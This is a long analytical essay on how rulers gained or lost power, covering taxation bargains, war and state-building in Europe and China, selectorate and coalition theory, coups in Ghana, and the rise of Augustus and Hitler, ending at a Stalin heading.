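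Rulers who relied on taxpayers tended to provide more public goods and accept more limits on their conduct, as part of a bargain. Farmers can hide grain, work less or move away, and collecting taxes from thousands of unwilling households is expensive. A ruler who needs their money therefore gets more of it if they think they are getting something in return. A ruler who can live off his own estates has less reason to care what they think. In eastern Congo, armed groups likewise offered protection where rising prices gave them something to tax, first at the coltan mines and later in the villages where people spent the money from gold.

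A comparison of thirty states at one period each cannot establish whether rulers relied on taxation before or after they provided good roads and fair courts. These services may make people richer and easier to tax, so a ruler who provides them could come to rely on taxation. States that left enough records for such a study are also unlikely to be typical. The price shocks in Congo are better evidence of cause and effect, though they cover only one region and a few years. Together, the comparison and the price shocks make it plausible that the source of a ruler's income affected how he governed, whether his predecessors had come to power by force or by agreement.

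### Moving in and out of hierarchy

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow doubted that centralised authority had a single origin. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) they argued that people had experimented with hierarchy for thousands of years, often adopting it for one purpose and later dropping it.

Some of their best examples are societies that changed with the seasons. According to Marcel Mauss's study of the Inuit, which Heldring summarises, people spent the summer in small bands under a chief with almost tyrannical authority over the hunt, and the winter in larger and more equal settlements. On the North American Plains, groups came together for the communal buffalo hunt and appointed a police force. The police could take the game of anyone who hunted out of turn, whip him and destroy his property, and they could kill him if he resisted. After the hunt,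 the groups separated and the police lost their authority. The anthropologist Robert Lowie wrote that for much of the year "the tribe simply did not exist as such".

Graeber and Wengrow also pointed to large settlements that seem to have had no rulers. Before 4000 BCE, people north of the Black Sea lived in settlements of up to a thousand houses, where archaeologists have found no palace, central store or fortification. Hunter-gatherers apparently built the carved stone pillars of Göbekli Tepe in Turkey, around 9500 BCE, and the huge earthworks at Poverty Point in Louisiana.

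The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah objected in *Digging for Utopia* (2021) that Graeber and Wengrow were too ready to treat a lack of evidence for kings as evidence of self-government. This is a fair objection to some of their cities, since a city run by a council might leave the same ruins as one run by a modest chief. It has less force against the Plains police, because observers described them. The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *Resetting History's Dial?* (2022) that Graeber and Wengrow gave too little weight to farming and other material conditions, and so could not explain why lasting hierarchy eventually prevailed almost everywhere. The fact that some hunters had seasonal chiefs does not show that Egyptian peasants could have ended a pharaoh's rule each year.

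The Plains hunts show that coercion alone does not make authority permanent. The police could whip and kill, which the chiefs Clastres studied could not, yet they still gave up this power. They were hunters with families to feed, and nobody supported them as police for the rest of the year. Once the groups had separated, the police also had no crowd to control. The threat of cavalry raids in any month would have removed both limits, because the community would have had to stay together and feed its armed men all year.

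## How did some European and Chinese rulers become absolute?

Most medieval European kings could not afford a permanent army. They lived mainly off their own lands, and in wartime they relied on lords who brought their own soldiers and could withdraw them or switch sides. Kings who wanted a new tax usually had to ask the estates, which were assemblies of nobles, clergy and townsmen. By 1700 several kings had permanent armies and no longer asked the estates for consent. They had become absolute monarchs, meaning that no assembly or court had a legal right to block them. A ruler in western China had reached a similar position some two thousand years earlier.

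### War, taxes and officials

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) argued that European rulers built states without intending to. In his account, a great lord defeats his neighbours and comes to dominate a large territory. To keep fighting, he takes men, food, transport and money from the people who live there, which requires tax collectors, accountants, courts and police. This administration and part of the army remain when the war ends, and he can use them against rivals at home. With fewer rivals, he can collect more and fight larger wars.

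Taxes seldom fell back to their old level after a war. Until the sixteenth century, the English expected their kings to live on their own property and to levy taxes only for war, but in 1534 and 1540 Henry VIII obtained taxes for other purposes. During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income.

The lords who brought soldiers to a king's wars were also best able to overthrow him. The Tudor kings and queens of England therefore broke up the lords' armed retinues and razed their fortresses, and Louis XIII of France began to do the same in the 1620s. But no king could afford enough officials to replace the lords in every district. According to Tilly, every European government before the French Revolution relied on local magnates to some extent. Kings gave them tax exemptions, honorary offices and claims on the treasury, so that they stood to lose if the king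 fell.

Tilly compared all this to organised crime. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for its reduction. Many governments fit the definition, because they provoke the wars they protect people from, and because their own tax collectors and soldiers are often the greatest danger to their subjects' livelihoods. He illustrated this with a model by the historian Frederic Lane. A prince collects 75 in tax, spends 50 on keeping enemies out and subjects obedient, and keeps the remaining 25. One of his merchants pays 10 of that tax, while foreign competitors each pay their own princes 15 for the same protection, so the merchant has an advantage of 5. Merchants like him gain from the racket and therefore have reason to support the prince.

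Tilly admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name". His sequence also does not always lead to an absolute ruler. He thought rulers conceded rights, assemblies and courts of appeal where ordinary people vigorously resisted war taxes. The outcome depended on whose money and service the ruler needed, and on what he had to give in return.

### Qin: land and rank for soldiers

In the fourth century BCE several large kingdoms were fighting over China. Duke Xiao, the ruler of Qin on the western edge, took on an adviser named Shang Yang, who began a series of reforms in about 356 BCE. The historian Sima Qian described them some 250 years later. Shang Yang grouped households in fives and tens and made each answer for the crimes of the others. He appointed magistrates to run counties. He also doubled the tax on households where two or more grown men lived together, which pushed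 sons to set up farms of their own that officials could register and tax.

He also took noble standing away from members of the ruling family who had done nothing in war, and let commoners earn ranks by fighting. According to the *Book of Lord Shang*, a collection partly written after his death, a soldier who brought back the head of an armoured enemy received a rank, farmland and a plot for a house.

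The old noble families lost their inherited claim to office and got nothing in return. Farmers gave taxes, labour, military service and information about their neighbours, and gained a chance of land and promotion. Nobody had negotiated this exchange, and no assembly could hold the duke to his side of it. The household groups also made resistance harder, because a farmer planning a revolt had to trust neighbours whom the law would punish for not reporting him.

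Shang Yang's enemies had him killed after Duke Xiao died in 338 BCE, but the new ruler kept his system. Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BCE. The empire collapsed within fifteen years, after a revolt that began among conscripts. Sima Qian wrote under the dynasty that replaced it, whose rulers had an interest in making Qin look cruel. But in 1975 archaeologists found Qin legal texts in an official's grave from about 217 BCE, and these confirm the ranks and the collective punishments. Shang Yang may not have introduced all of them himself.

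In *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005), the political scientist Victoria Hui argued that Qin raised armies by registering and conscripting its own farmers, while European kings often hired mercenaries, borrowed money and sold offices. These shortcuts raised troops and cash quickly but left the kings dependent on contractors, lenders and officeholders.

### Brandenburg: the nobles keep their peasants

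Frederick William, the Elector of Brandenburg, ruled several scattered territories in northern Germany and on the Baltic. Foreign armies had devastated Brandenburg during the Thirty Years' War (1618–48), and he wanted a permanent army of his own. The estates, which were dominated by nobles, had to approve the taxes for it.

In 1653 the estates of Brandenburg granted Elector Frederick William 530,000 thalers over six years. In return he confirmed the nobles' privileges, including their tax exemption and their right to judge their own peasants. Where serfdom was customary, a peasant who claimed to be free now had to prove it. He also promised to consult the estates on important matters.

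The nobles presumably expected Frederick William to come back for more money when the six years were over. But in 1655 war broke out between Sweden and Poland, and he used it to collect more than the estates had granted, sending soldiers where people would not pay. Brandenburg's full assembly never met again. The commissioners who supplied the army gradually took over collecting taxes.

The nobles resisted little, partly because they had kept control of their estates and the taxes they had given up their say over fell mainly on other people. Frederick William still needed them to command his troops and govern the countryside, but he dealt with them individually, and they had no meeting at which they could refuse him together. The peasants had no part in the bargain. This fits the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's remark, which Tilly quotes with approval, that a ruler's legitimacy depends more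 on other power-holders than on the people he rules.

Historians disagree about how much the nobles gained. William Hagen argued that their promised control over peasants was worth less than it seemed, because the Thirty Years' War had made labour so scarce that peasants could often bargain for easier terms regardless of the law.

The state that grew out of this bargain, which became known as Prussia, was unusually military. Tilly attributed this to its small population, which meant it needed far more administrative effort to match the armies of larger neighbours. Its army grew from 37,000 men in 1700 to 181,000 in 1780. Prussia seized Silesia from Austria in 1740 and later more than doubled the tax revenue there. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, report that historians generally credit the increase to salaried officials, who replaced private tax collectors,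 and to the suppression of the Silesian estates.

### Denmark: the commoners side with the king

Denmark's nobles did worse. They had long elected the king, though always from the same family, and each new king had to sign a charter that limited his powers. In a war with Sweden that began in 1657, Denmark lost its provinces across the Sound, the strait at the entrance to the Baltic. Swedish troops besieged Copenhagen, and its citizens helped defend it. When peace came in 1660, the crown was deeply in debt.

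King Frederick III summoned the estates to raise money. The clergy and townsmen demanded that the nobles pay like everyone else, but the nobles tried to keep their exemption. The leaders of the two lower estates, probably in league with the court, then proposed making the crown hereditary, which would take away the nobles' main means of bargaining with a new king. When the nobles hesitated, Frederick had the city gates closed and put the garrison and the citizens' militia on alert, and the nobles gave in.

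The Danish estates cancelled the king's charter but could not agree on what should replace it, so they left the matter to him. In January 1661 he sent round a document granting him absolute power, and members of the estates signed it. The Royal Law of 1665 placed him above all human laws and forbade him only to abandon the Lutheran faith, divide the kingdom or change the succession. Denmark had no further assembly of estates until the 1830s, and its kings remained absolute until 1848.

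Townsmen gained access to high office and the right to own noble land, and the crown paid some of its creditors with royal estates. Peasants gained little, and their taxes rose. The nobles lost their political monopoly, though they later recovered part of their tax exemption.

Each group had something to gain or avoid in 1660, but none kept a way to withdraw its consent later. The townsmen wanted protection from the nobles' privileges and got it from a king they could not restrain either. With soldiers at the gates, it is also hard to call the nobles' consent free. Frederick used the commoners to overcome the nobles, so he needed divided subjects more than a large army. The elector of Brandenburg had done the reverse, satisfying the nobles at the commoners' expense.

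### France: did Louis XIV command the elites or pay them?

Nineteenth-century historians such as Alexis de Tocqueville thought that Louis XIV, who took personal charge of the government in 1661, had centralised France by breaking the nobles. Swann (2003) sets out their case in *Provincial Power and Absolute Monarchy*. The Estates General, France's national assembly, did not meet between 1614 and 1789. From the 1630s the crown sent out intendants, commissioners it could dismiss at any time, to take over work from officials who owned their posts. Judges and great nobles drove the young Louis from Paris during the Fronde, a series of revolts between 1648 and 1653. He later kept the nobles at his palace at Versailles, away from their provinces. In 1673 he ordered the *parlements*, the high courts, to register his laws before making any objections.

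Later historians questioned almost every part of this account. Beik (2005), in *The Absolutism of Louis XIV as Social Collaboration*, describes a newer view in which the king ruled by compromising and sharing resources with powerful people at court and in the provinces. Beik's evidence came largely from Languedoc, a southern province with its own provincial estates. It had been rebellious under Richelieu and Mazarin, the chief ministers before 1661. Louis XIV let its leading families keep control of local tax collection, and they kept much of the money. He also gave them pensions and consulted them about quartering his troops. They in turn voted money, contributed to a canal and joined eagerly in persecuting the Protestant minority.

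James Collins found much the same in Brittany, where landowners and lawyers did well and the peasants paid. The intendants also look less powerful in this research. There were only a few dozen of them, their districts were large and often hostile, and provoking a revolt could ruin an intendant's career, so they needed local goodwill. Nobles had their own reasons to go to Versailles, since the king handed out offices, commands and pensions. He did so more evenly than Richelieu and Mazarin had, and nobles who expected a share had less reason to rebel.

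The sale of offices bound king and elites together. Buyers could leave an office to their heirs if they paid the crown a sixtieth of its official value each year. Once they had invested in an office, the crown could threaten to create competing offices or take away their privileges, and the officeholders would then offer a large sum to be left alone. This was a protection racket in Tilly's sense, since the king charged them for relief from a danger he had created. The king also got cheaper credit this way, because the officeholders borrowed the money as a body, at much lower interest than lenders would have charged him.

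Parts of the older view still have good support. John Hurt, whose research Swann finds persuasive, argued that the law of 1673 severely weakened the *parlements*, which had often used long debates to delay royal laws. By the end of the reign, the judges' offices had lost value and brought in little income, and many judges were heavily in debt. It is hard to describe them as partners who had benefited from collaboration. When Bretons rebelled in 1675, the king punished them harshly. In 1710, during a long war, he successfully imposed a new direct tax on the privileged as well as commoners.

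The evidence for collaboration also comes mainly from provinces with their own estates, where local elites were best able to defend themselves, and many of the studies stop about halfway through the reign. The arrangement was tested hardest after 1688, when Louis fought most of Europe. Collins, in *The State in Early Modern France*, also argues that the monarchical state matured late, between 1690 and 1730.

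The two views partly answer different questions. Nobody could legally stop Louis XIV, as Tocqueville's successors held, but he could not have governed Languedoc without its leading families, as Beik argues. Louis needed nobles, judges and financiers, but each group depended on him separately for its income and rank, and the country had no national assembly in which they could refuse him together. This arrangement lasted as long as the crown could borrow. In 1788, the government of Louis XVI was close to bankruptcy and summoned the Estates General, and within a year it had lost control of the country.

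### England: a promise the king could not break

England also fought expensive wars, but its king lost power over taxation. In 1688 William of Orange, the ruling prince of the Dutch Republic, invaded at the invitation of James II's English opponents, and James fled. Parliament offered the crown to William and his wife Mary on terms that included a ban on taxes without its consent.

The economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that these limits made the government stronger. Earlier kings had forced rich subjects to lend them money and had repaid it late or not at all. These kings could also dismiss judges who ruled against them. In 1672 Charles II suspended most payments on his debts. Lenders who expect this charge more interest or refuse to lend.

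Suppose, with invented figures, that lenders want to earn 5% on average and think there is a one-in-five chance that the king will repay nothing. A loan of 100 must then return 105 on average, so the king has to promise 105 ÷ 0.8, or about 131, which is 31% interest. If the chance of default falls to 2%, he has to offer only about 7%. A king cannot lower the rate just by promising to repay, because he could break that promise as easily as the last one. After 1688 the English king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms, and many of its members lent to the government or represented people who did.

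According to North and Weingast, the government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its loans fell from as much as 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. This slow fall is a problem for their argument. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the cost of borrowing stayed high and unstable for decades after the revolution, and moved with wars and political upheavals. David Stasavage argued that lenders gained confidence only when the Whigs, the party many of them supported, had firm control of Parliament. A parliament can also default if its majority wants to. The evidence supports the view that lenders trusted a government they could influence, but not that the settlement of 1688 reassured them at once.

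French kings had the same difficulty and partly overcame it by borrowing through their officeholders, but they could still take back privileges they had confirmed. An English king, however, could no longer overrule the people who guaranteed his debts, and he could fight much larger wars than before as long as Parliament agreed to pay for them.

### Poland: one deputy could refuse

The nobles of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth also elected their king and controlled taxation through an assembly, the Sejm. From 1652 they accepted that a single deputy could end a session and void its work. During the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws.

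War had given the Polish nobles good reason to build a stronger army. A Cossack revolt in 1648 led to invasions by Russia and Sweden, and the Swedes occupied much of the country in 1655. But many nobles feared that a king with a permanent army would use it against them. Their fear was reasonable, since Frederick William was using his army against the nobles in neighbouring Prussia. He had ruled the Duchy of Prussia as a vassal of the Polish crown until 1657, when he gained full control of it in return for changing sides in the war.

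In 1717 the Polish Sejm limited the army to 24,000 men. Neighbouring governments wanted Poland weak, and could keep it weak by bribing a deputy to use his veto. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, and Russia invaded the following year. By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country.

England and Poland both had assemblies that could refuse the king money. In England a majority could approve a tax that the minority also had to pay, whereas in Poland every member had to agree. This suggests that an assembly weakens a state only if it cannot bind its own members, although geography may also have contributed, since England had the sea around it and Poland had three powerful neighbours.

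### Does past war predict high taxes?

Tilly's sequence implies that countries with more war in their past should be better at collecting taxes. Besley and Persson tested this on 103 countries in *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009). They calculated the share of years each country had spent at war with outsiders from 1816, or from independence if later, to 1975. They then compared that share with taxes from 1975 onwards, allowing for how long each country had been a democracy and for the origins of its legal system.

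Countries that had spent more years at war raised more tax and relied less on customs duties, which are easy to collect at a border. A country that had spent ten percentage points more of its years at war than another had total taxes about 0.06 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and the link was similar for income taxes. These differences are large, but so is a gap of ten percentage points, since the average country had been at war in only 3% of its years.

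Besley and Persson do not claim that war caused the higher taxes. A rich government with good tax collectors may fight more often. Some of the correlations weaken when they compare countries only with others in the same region, so part of the pattern reflects the difference between western Europe and places such as Africa. The data also leave out states that wars destroyed, so the study is likely to overstate how much war strengthens a state.

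Gennaioli and Voth tried to explain why war strengthened some states and ruined others. In their model, the winner of a war takes the loser's tax revenue, and money can have a large or small effect on who wins. Ignoring the cost of fighting, suppose one ruler collects 100 and the other 50. If money has no effect, each has an even chance of winning and can expect half of the combined 150, or 75. The poorer ruler gains 25 by fighting and the richer one loses 25, so raising taxes mostly makes a ruler a more attractive target. If money matters enough that the richer ruler wins four times out of five, he can expect 120 and his opponent only 30, and raising taxes becomes worthwhile.

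Gaining control of taxes is harder in a divided country, where the ruler must first buy off or fight many local power-holders. When money decides wars, a ruler who expects to lose even with those taxes may not try to gain control of them. War should then widen the gap between cohesive states and divided ones.

Gennaioli and Voth place the change around 1650, after cannon, new fortifications and permanent armies had made war far more expensive. Using data on 374 battles, they found that the side with more revenue won less than half the time between 1500 and 1650, but won consistently more often after that. The contrast is somewhat uncertain because their main statistical comparison includes only 38 battles from the earlier period, compared with 215 from the later one. The estimated effect of money is 0.45 before 1650 and 0.62 after, but both estimates are too imprecise to establish that the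 effect grew.

They also tracked tax revenue per person in 17 European states up to 1780, measured in days of an urban worker's wages. In England it rose from 1.5 days to 15.5, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell from 1.7 to 1.5. They used each state's size, its ethnic diversity and the number of separate states that existed on its territory in 1300 to class it as cohesive or divided.

| Outcome per half-century | Type of state | Before 1650 | After 1650 |
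|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that taxes fell relative to wages | Cohesive | 0% | 12.5% |
| | Divided | 12.5% | 33% |
| Growth in taxes compared with other states (standard deviations) | Cohesive | −0.14 | +0.13 |
| | Divided | +0.22 | −0.25 |

The divided states were catching up before 1650 and fell behind afterwards. Poland's total revenue was half of England's in 1500 and a twentieth of it in 1780. When money mattered more in battle, taxes rose in both divided and cohesive states, but about two and a half times as much in the cohesive ones. This comparison uses 53 observations. The difference between the groups narrowly misses the usual thresholds of statistical significance once the economists control for permanent differences between countries. The pattern fits their theory well, but a handful of unusual states could have produced it.

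We can't tell from either study whether taxpayers wanted the wars they paid for. Besley and Persson treat defence as a public good that both rulers and subjects value. Gennaioli and Voth think early modern princes often fought for their own glory, which is closer to Tilly's view of rulers as racketeers.

*Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* reviews other scholars' proposals that war builds states only under further conditions. Some think that a state must already be fairly capable, or so densely populated that losing land would be worse than fighting for it. They point to Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries as places where rivalry did not have the effect that Tilly described in Europe.

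Qin, which rose during China's Warring States period, had a conscript army, registered households and appointed magistrates long before anyone had cannon. It fed its soldiers on tax grain and rewarded them with land and rank. This is difficult to reconcile with Gennaioli and Voth, who also count the Warring States period among the times when frequent war did not create highly capable, centralised states. A ruler could evidently centralise without much money if he could reach farmers directly, take their labour and harvests, and conscript their sons.

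## How do leaders take over a state from within?

Duke Xiao of Qin and Louis XIV inherited their thrones. Caesar and Augustus in Rome, Hitler in Germany and Stalin in the Soviet Union began with offices that had a time limit or from which colleagues could dismiss them, and ended up ruling for life. Early on, each of these four depended on people who could have stopped him.

### How many supporters does a ruler need?

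A dictator can't guard his own palace, arrest his opponents and collect the taxes by himself. Hume observed that even a despot has to lead his guards by their opinion. In *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) call the supporters a leader needs to stay in power his "winning coalition". If enough of them go over to a rival and he cannot quickly replace them, he loses power.

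These supporters come from a larger group, the selectorate, which includes everyone with some chance of becoming essential. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was made up of 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union it included almost every citizen, though each had only a tiny chance. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq could vote, but his coalition was the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen.

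Suppose, with invented figures, that a ruler has a budget of 1,000 and 10,000 subjects. He can divide the money among his essential supporters or spend it on clean water, which is worth 5 to every subject. If he has ten essential supporters, each would get 100, and they will prefer the money. If he has a thousand, each would get only 1, and they will prefer the water. With 200, each would get 5 either way. The water is worth 50,000 to the whole population, but if a ruler with ten essential supporters paid for it, he would lose them to any rival who offered cash.

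The size of the selectorate affects how much the ruler must pay to keep his supporters. A rival may need a defector's help on the day of the takeover and drop him afterwards. If the rival then picks his ten supporters at random from a selectorate of 20, the defector has an even chance of being paid 100, which is worth 50 on average, so the ruler can keep him loyal for slightly more than 50. If the selectorate has 1,000 members, the defector's chance is one in a hundred, and the ruler needs to pay him only slightly more than 1. A voter who wants clean water risks much less by switching, because he can drink it whoever is in power.

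A leader who cares only about staying in office would therefore want a small coalition and a large selectorate, as in a country with universal suffrage and rigged elections. Which supporters are essential depends on the work the ruler needs done, so the coalition could also shrink if AI did that work.

*The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003) tested the theory at length. Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, so the test had to separate the effect of coalition size from the effects of democracy's other features. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) argues that the test failed to do this. The 2003 book had replaced each country's democracy score with the part of the score that coalition size and the selectorate could not predict. This credited coalition size with every effect it shared with democracy, exactly as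 leaving democracy out of the analysis would have done. When Clarke and Stone put the ordinary score back, 33 of 70 results lost statistical significance or reversed direction. The book had estimated that the largest coalitions added nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy, more than four times the corrected estimate.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the statistical point and ran new tests without the faulty method. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. Measuring the coalition is a harder problem. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* argues that the concept is of doubtful use in dictatorships where no formal rules govern who takes power. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a better measure, which generally predicted government policy more accurately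 than eight standard indicators of regime type, even among non-democracies. The link between broad support and public goods now looks fairly solid, although much of the evidence comes from the theory's inventors.

Broad support also seems to help a regime last. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) summarises research on regimes between 1789 and 2020. An otherwise average regime with one supporting social group had about a 10% chance of breaking down in the following year, compared with less than 4% for a regime with ten or more. But a numerically larger coalition reduced only the risk of popular uprisings, not the risk of a military coup or a self-coup, in which a sitting leader unlawfully extends his power.

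### The danger from allies

Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that a dictator has two problems: controlling the population and sharing power with the allies who help him do it. No court can enforce an agreement between him and his allies, and either side may turn to violence.

Svolik examined how authoritarian leaders lost power between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left by a constitutional procedure such as an election. He could establish what had happened in 303 cases.

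| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The categories overlap. Svolik's example of a popular uprising is Romania in December 1989, when a crowd of about 100,000 turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu. He ordered the security forces to disperse it, but as protests spread the army refused to keep using force, and within three days he was under arrest. In other countries, insiders have removed a leader because crowds were already protesting. The count is therefore poor evidence that dictators can ignore the public, but much better evidence that they seldom fall while their colleagues and soldiers support them.

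Allies who can remove a dictator may still let him become too strong to remove. Suppose a dictator has agreed to give an ally 10 a year but cuts this to 9. If the ally rebels and wins, he gets 10, but if he loses, he gets nothing. If he has an 80% chance of winning, rebelling is worth 8 to him on average, so he accepts the 9. The dictator then uses his gain to put his own men in key posts, which lowers the ally's chance of winning to 70%. Now the dictator can cut the ally's share to anything above 7 without provoking a rebellion.

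After enough rounds of this, the allies can no longer threaten him. Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat and thinks he should be rare, since most would-be autocrats meet resistance on the way. Allies can improve their chances of resisting him through a council or politburo that meets regularly under fixed rules, because they will then notice sooner when he breaks a rule. Leaders seem to get away with more over time. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023) found that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they rule, though coalition size had a larger effect.

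### Why officers join a coup

Insiders who want to remove a leader by force usually start with a small part of the army. *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Singh, covers 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. Singh thinks officers mainly want to avoid a war within the army and to be on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. He rejects the ideas that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, or that officers back the side they prefer, as in an election.

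Suppose 100 rebels seize the centre of a capital where 5,000 other soldiers are stationed. If the colonels expect one another to stay loyal, they will crush the rebels within hours. If each believes that most others have already changed sides, he will join the rebels or stay in his barracks, and the belief will come true. Singh calls this "making a fact". Plotters value a radio station because a broadcast reaches all the officers at once, and each knows that the others have heard it too.

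The plotters' rank matters for the same reason. When a chief of staff announces that the army has taken over, other officers have reason to believe him, whereas a sergeant has to convince them that anyone is following him. Singh found that coups by higher-ranking officers succeeded more often.

Singh's main evidence comes from Ghana. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) counts ten coups or attempts there between 1967 and 1981. Singh and his associates interviewed participants and bystanders, and he compared plots by senior officers, middle-ranking officers and ordinary soldiers. In April 1967, Lieutenant Samuel Arthur and about 120 men drove to the capital, Accra. *NLC member Lt. Gen. Emmanuel Kotoka killed in coup attempt* (EAUMF) recounts that Arthur announced on Radio Ghana that he had taken over the country, and that men led by another lieutenant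 in the plot killed a general from the ruling military council. The coup failed and both lieutenants were executed, but such a small force probably could not have got that far if the rest of the army had reacted at once.

In June 1979, Ghanaian soldiers freed Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings from prison, where he was awaiting judgment for a failed mutiny a few weeks earlier. Their revolt succeeded, although it came from the army's lower ranks and loyal officers fought back. GhanaWeb's *Why soldiers failed to overthrow J.J. Rawlings in 1983 despite capturing GBC* (2024) reports that rebels captured the state broadcaster in 1983, when Rawlings was in power again, but failed to overthrow him.

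Holding the radio station is therefore not enough. Singh's theory requires only that officers believe the rebels are winning, so the failure in 1983 does not refute it. But if we infer what officers believed from who won, the theory will fit every coup. Singh's interviews offer separate evidence of those beliefs, though people may remember an outcome as more obvious than it was. Reviewing Singh's book, Sutton (2016) found the Ghanaian cases convincing but the statistics less so, because high-ranking officers may succeed simply by commanding more force. He also doubted that officers always care more about avoiding bloodshed than about their own interests and beliefs.

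### Rome: from an emergency office to an emperor

The Roman Republic gave most high offices to two or more men at once, for one year. In an emergency, one of the two consuls who headed the government that year could name a dictator with sole command for up to six months. Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the office of dictator after it had been vacant for 120 years.

In 88 BC the consul Sulla lawfully held the command of a war in the East. When an assembly transferred the command to his rival Gaius Marius, Sulla asked his soldiers to march on Rome. All but one of his senior officers deserted him. The soldiers could also have refused, but they followed him because they hoped for plunder in the East and, according to the historian Appian, feared that Marius would take other men there instead.

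Sulla left for the war and had to fight his way back into Italy five years later. In 82 BC an assembly passed a law that made him dictator, with no time limit, to write laws and restore order. The appointment was formally legal, but his army had already taken the city and he was publishing lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. He resigned within a few years.

Julius Caesar invaded Italy in 49 BC when the Senate ordered him to give up his army. He then served as dictator for eleven days, and later received terms of a year, ten years and finally, in early 44 BC, life. The Senate and assemblies voted him these powers while he controlled the army. He was still vulnerable to his allies, and in March 44 BC about sixty senators conspired to kill him. Many of them had accepted pardons or posts from him. But they had not won over his veterans, who were waiting for the land he had promised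 them.

That autumn Caesar's nineteen-year-old heir, Octavian, used his own money to recruit these veterans, although he had no right to raise an army. In January 43 BC the Senate gave him a lawful command because it needed his troops against Caesar's former deputy, Mark Antony. This was the Senate's best chance to refuse him, though a refusal might have driven him to Antony's side. By August it was denying him a consulship, so he marched on Rome and took the consulship by force. In November he and Antony, now allies, obtained a law that gave them and a third commander, Lepidus, power over the state for five years.

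Octavian defeated Antony in 31 BC, which left him in control of all the legions. In January 27 BC he formally returned his powers to the Senate and people. The Senate gave him a ten-year command over the provinces where most of the army was stationed, along with the name Augustus. Four years later he stopped holding the consulship every year and received a tribune's powers for life, which let him propose laws and veto the acts of other officials. In 22 BC a crowd demanded that he become dictator. He declined the title, which he did not need and which had helped to get Caesar killed.

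The Senate could still legally have refused to renew Augustus's command, but in practice only the soldiers could have removed him, and he made sure that he was the one who paid them. From AD 6 a special treasury, funded by new taxes and a large gift from him, paid their retirement bonuses, so they no longer had to depend on an ambitious general for land. His successors still depended on their guards. In AD 41 officers of the imperial bodyguard killed Augustus's great-grandson Caligula, and the guard chose the next emperor.

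### Germany: eighteen months of lawful and unlawful steps

Adolf Hitler's Nazi Party won 33% of the vote in November 1932, which was not enough to govern alone. Franz von Papen, a conservative former chancellor, persuaded President Paul von Hindenburg to put Hitler at the head of a coalition. Only three cabinet members, including Hitler, were Nazis, and Papen expected to control them. But one of the three, Hermann Göring, took charge of the police in Prussia, home to about three-fifths of Germany's population. Within weeks he had enrolled some 50,000 auxiliary police, mostly Nazi paramilitaries.

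| Date | Step | Legal basis | Who could still have refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 1933 | Hitler becomes chancellor | Appointment by the president | Hindenburg and the conservative ministers |
| 28 February 1933 | Decree suspends civil liberties and lets the cabinet take over state governments | The president's emergency powers | Hindenburg, who signed it |
| 23 March 1933 | Enabling Act lets the cabinet make laws without parliament for four years | Two-thirds vote in the Reichstag, after arrests | The remaining parties, though with less chance of success |
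| March to July 1933 | Nazis take over the states, break the unions and eliminate the other parties | Decrees and cabinet laws, backed by violence | The army and the president |
| 30 June to 2 July 1934 | Killing of paramilitary leaders and other rivals | None at the time; a cabinet law approved it afterwards | The army and the president |
| 1–2 August 1934 | Hitler takes over the presidency, and soldiers swear loyalty to him | Cabinet law, although the Enabling Act protected the president's powers | Army commanders |

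The February decree followed a fire in the Reichstag, the parliament building. The government blamed the fire on a Communist uprising, and police jailed thousands of Communists. None of the 81 Communist deputies elected in March could take their seats. Another 26 deputies, all Social Democrats, missed the vote on the Enabling Act, some of them because they were in custody or in hiding. Armed Nazis surrounded the building where the deputies voted. The act passed by 444 votes to 94, and only the Social Democrats opposed it.

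The Catholic Centre Party, with 73 deputies, voted in favour after Hitler promised to respect the rights of the churches. In a full house of 647, its votes would have been decisive, since the act would have had 69% with them and only about 57% without. But with so many opponents missing, the government would have had about 69% of the votes cast even if the whole party had voted against. Because of the arrests, the party could have blocked the act only by organising a boycott.

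The army could still have acted against Hitler. Its commanders worried mainly about the SA, the Nazi paramilitary force, whose leader, Ernst Röhm, wanted it to absorb the army. Hitler had Röhm and dozens of others shot, and the army supplied weapons and transport to the killers. The dead included two generals, one of them Kurt von Schleicher, Hitler's predecessor as chancellor. The commanders accepted the generals' deaths because they wanted to be rid of the SA. President Hindenburg, the only person who could legally dismiss Hitler, died a month later, and the defence minister had every soldier swear an oath to Hitler by name.

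### Stalin: choosing the people who choose

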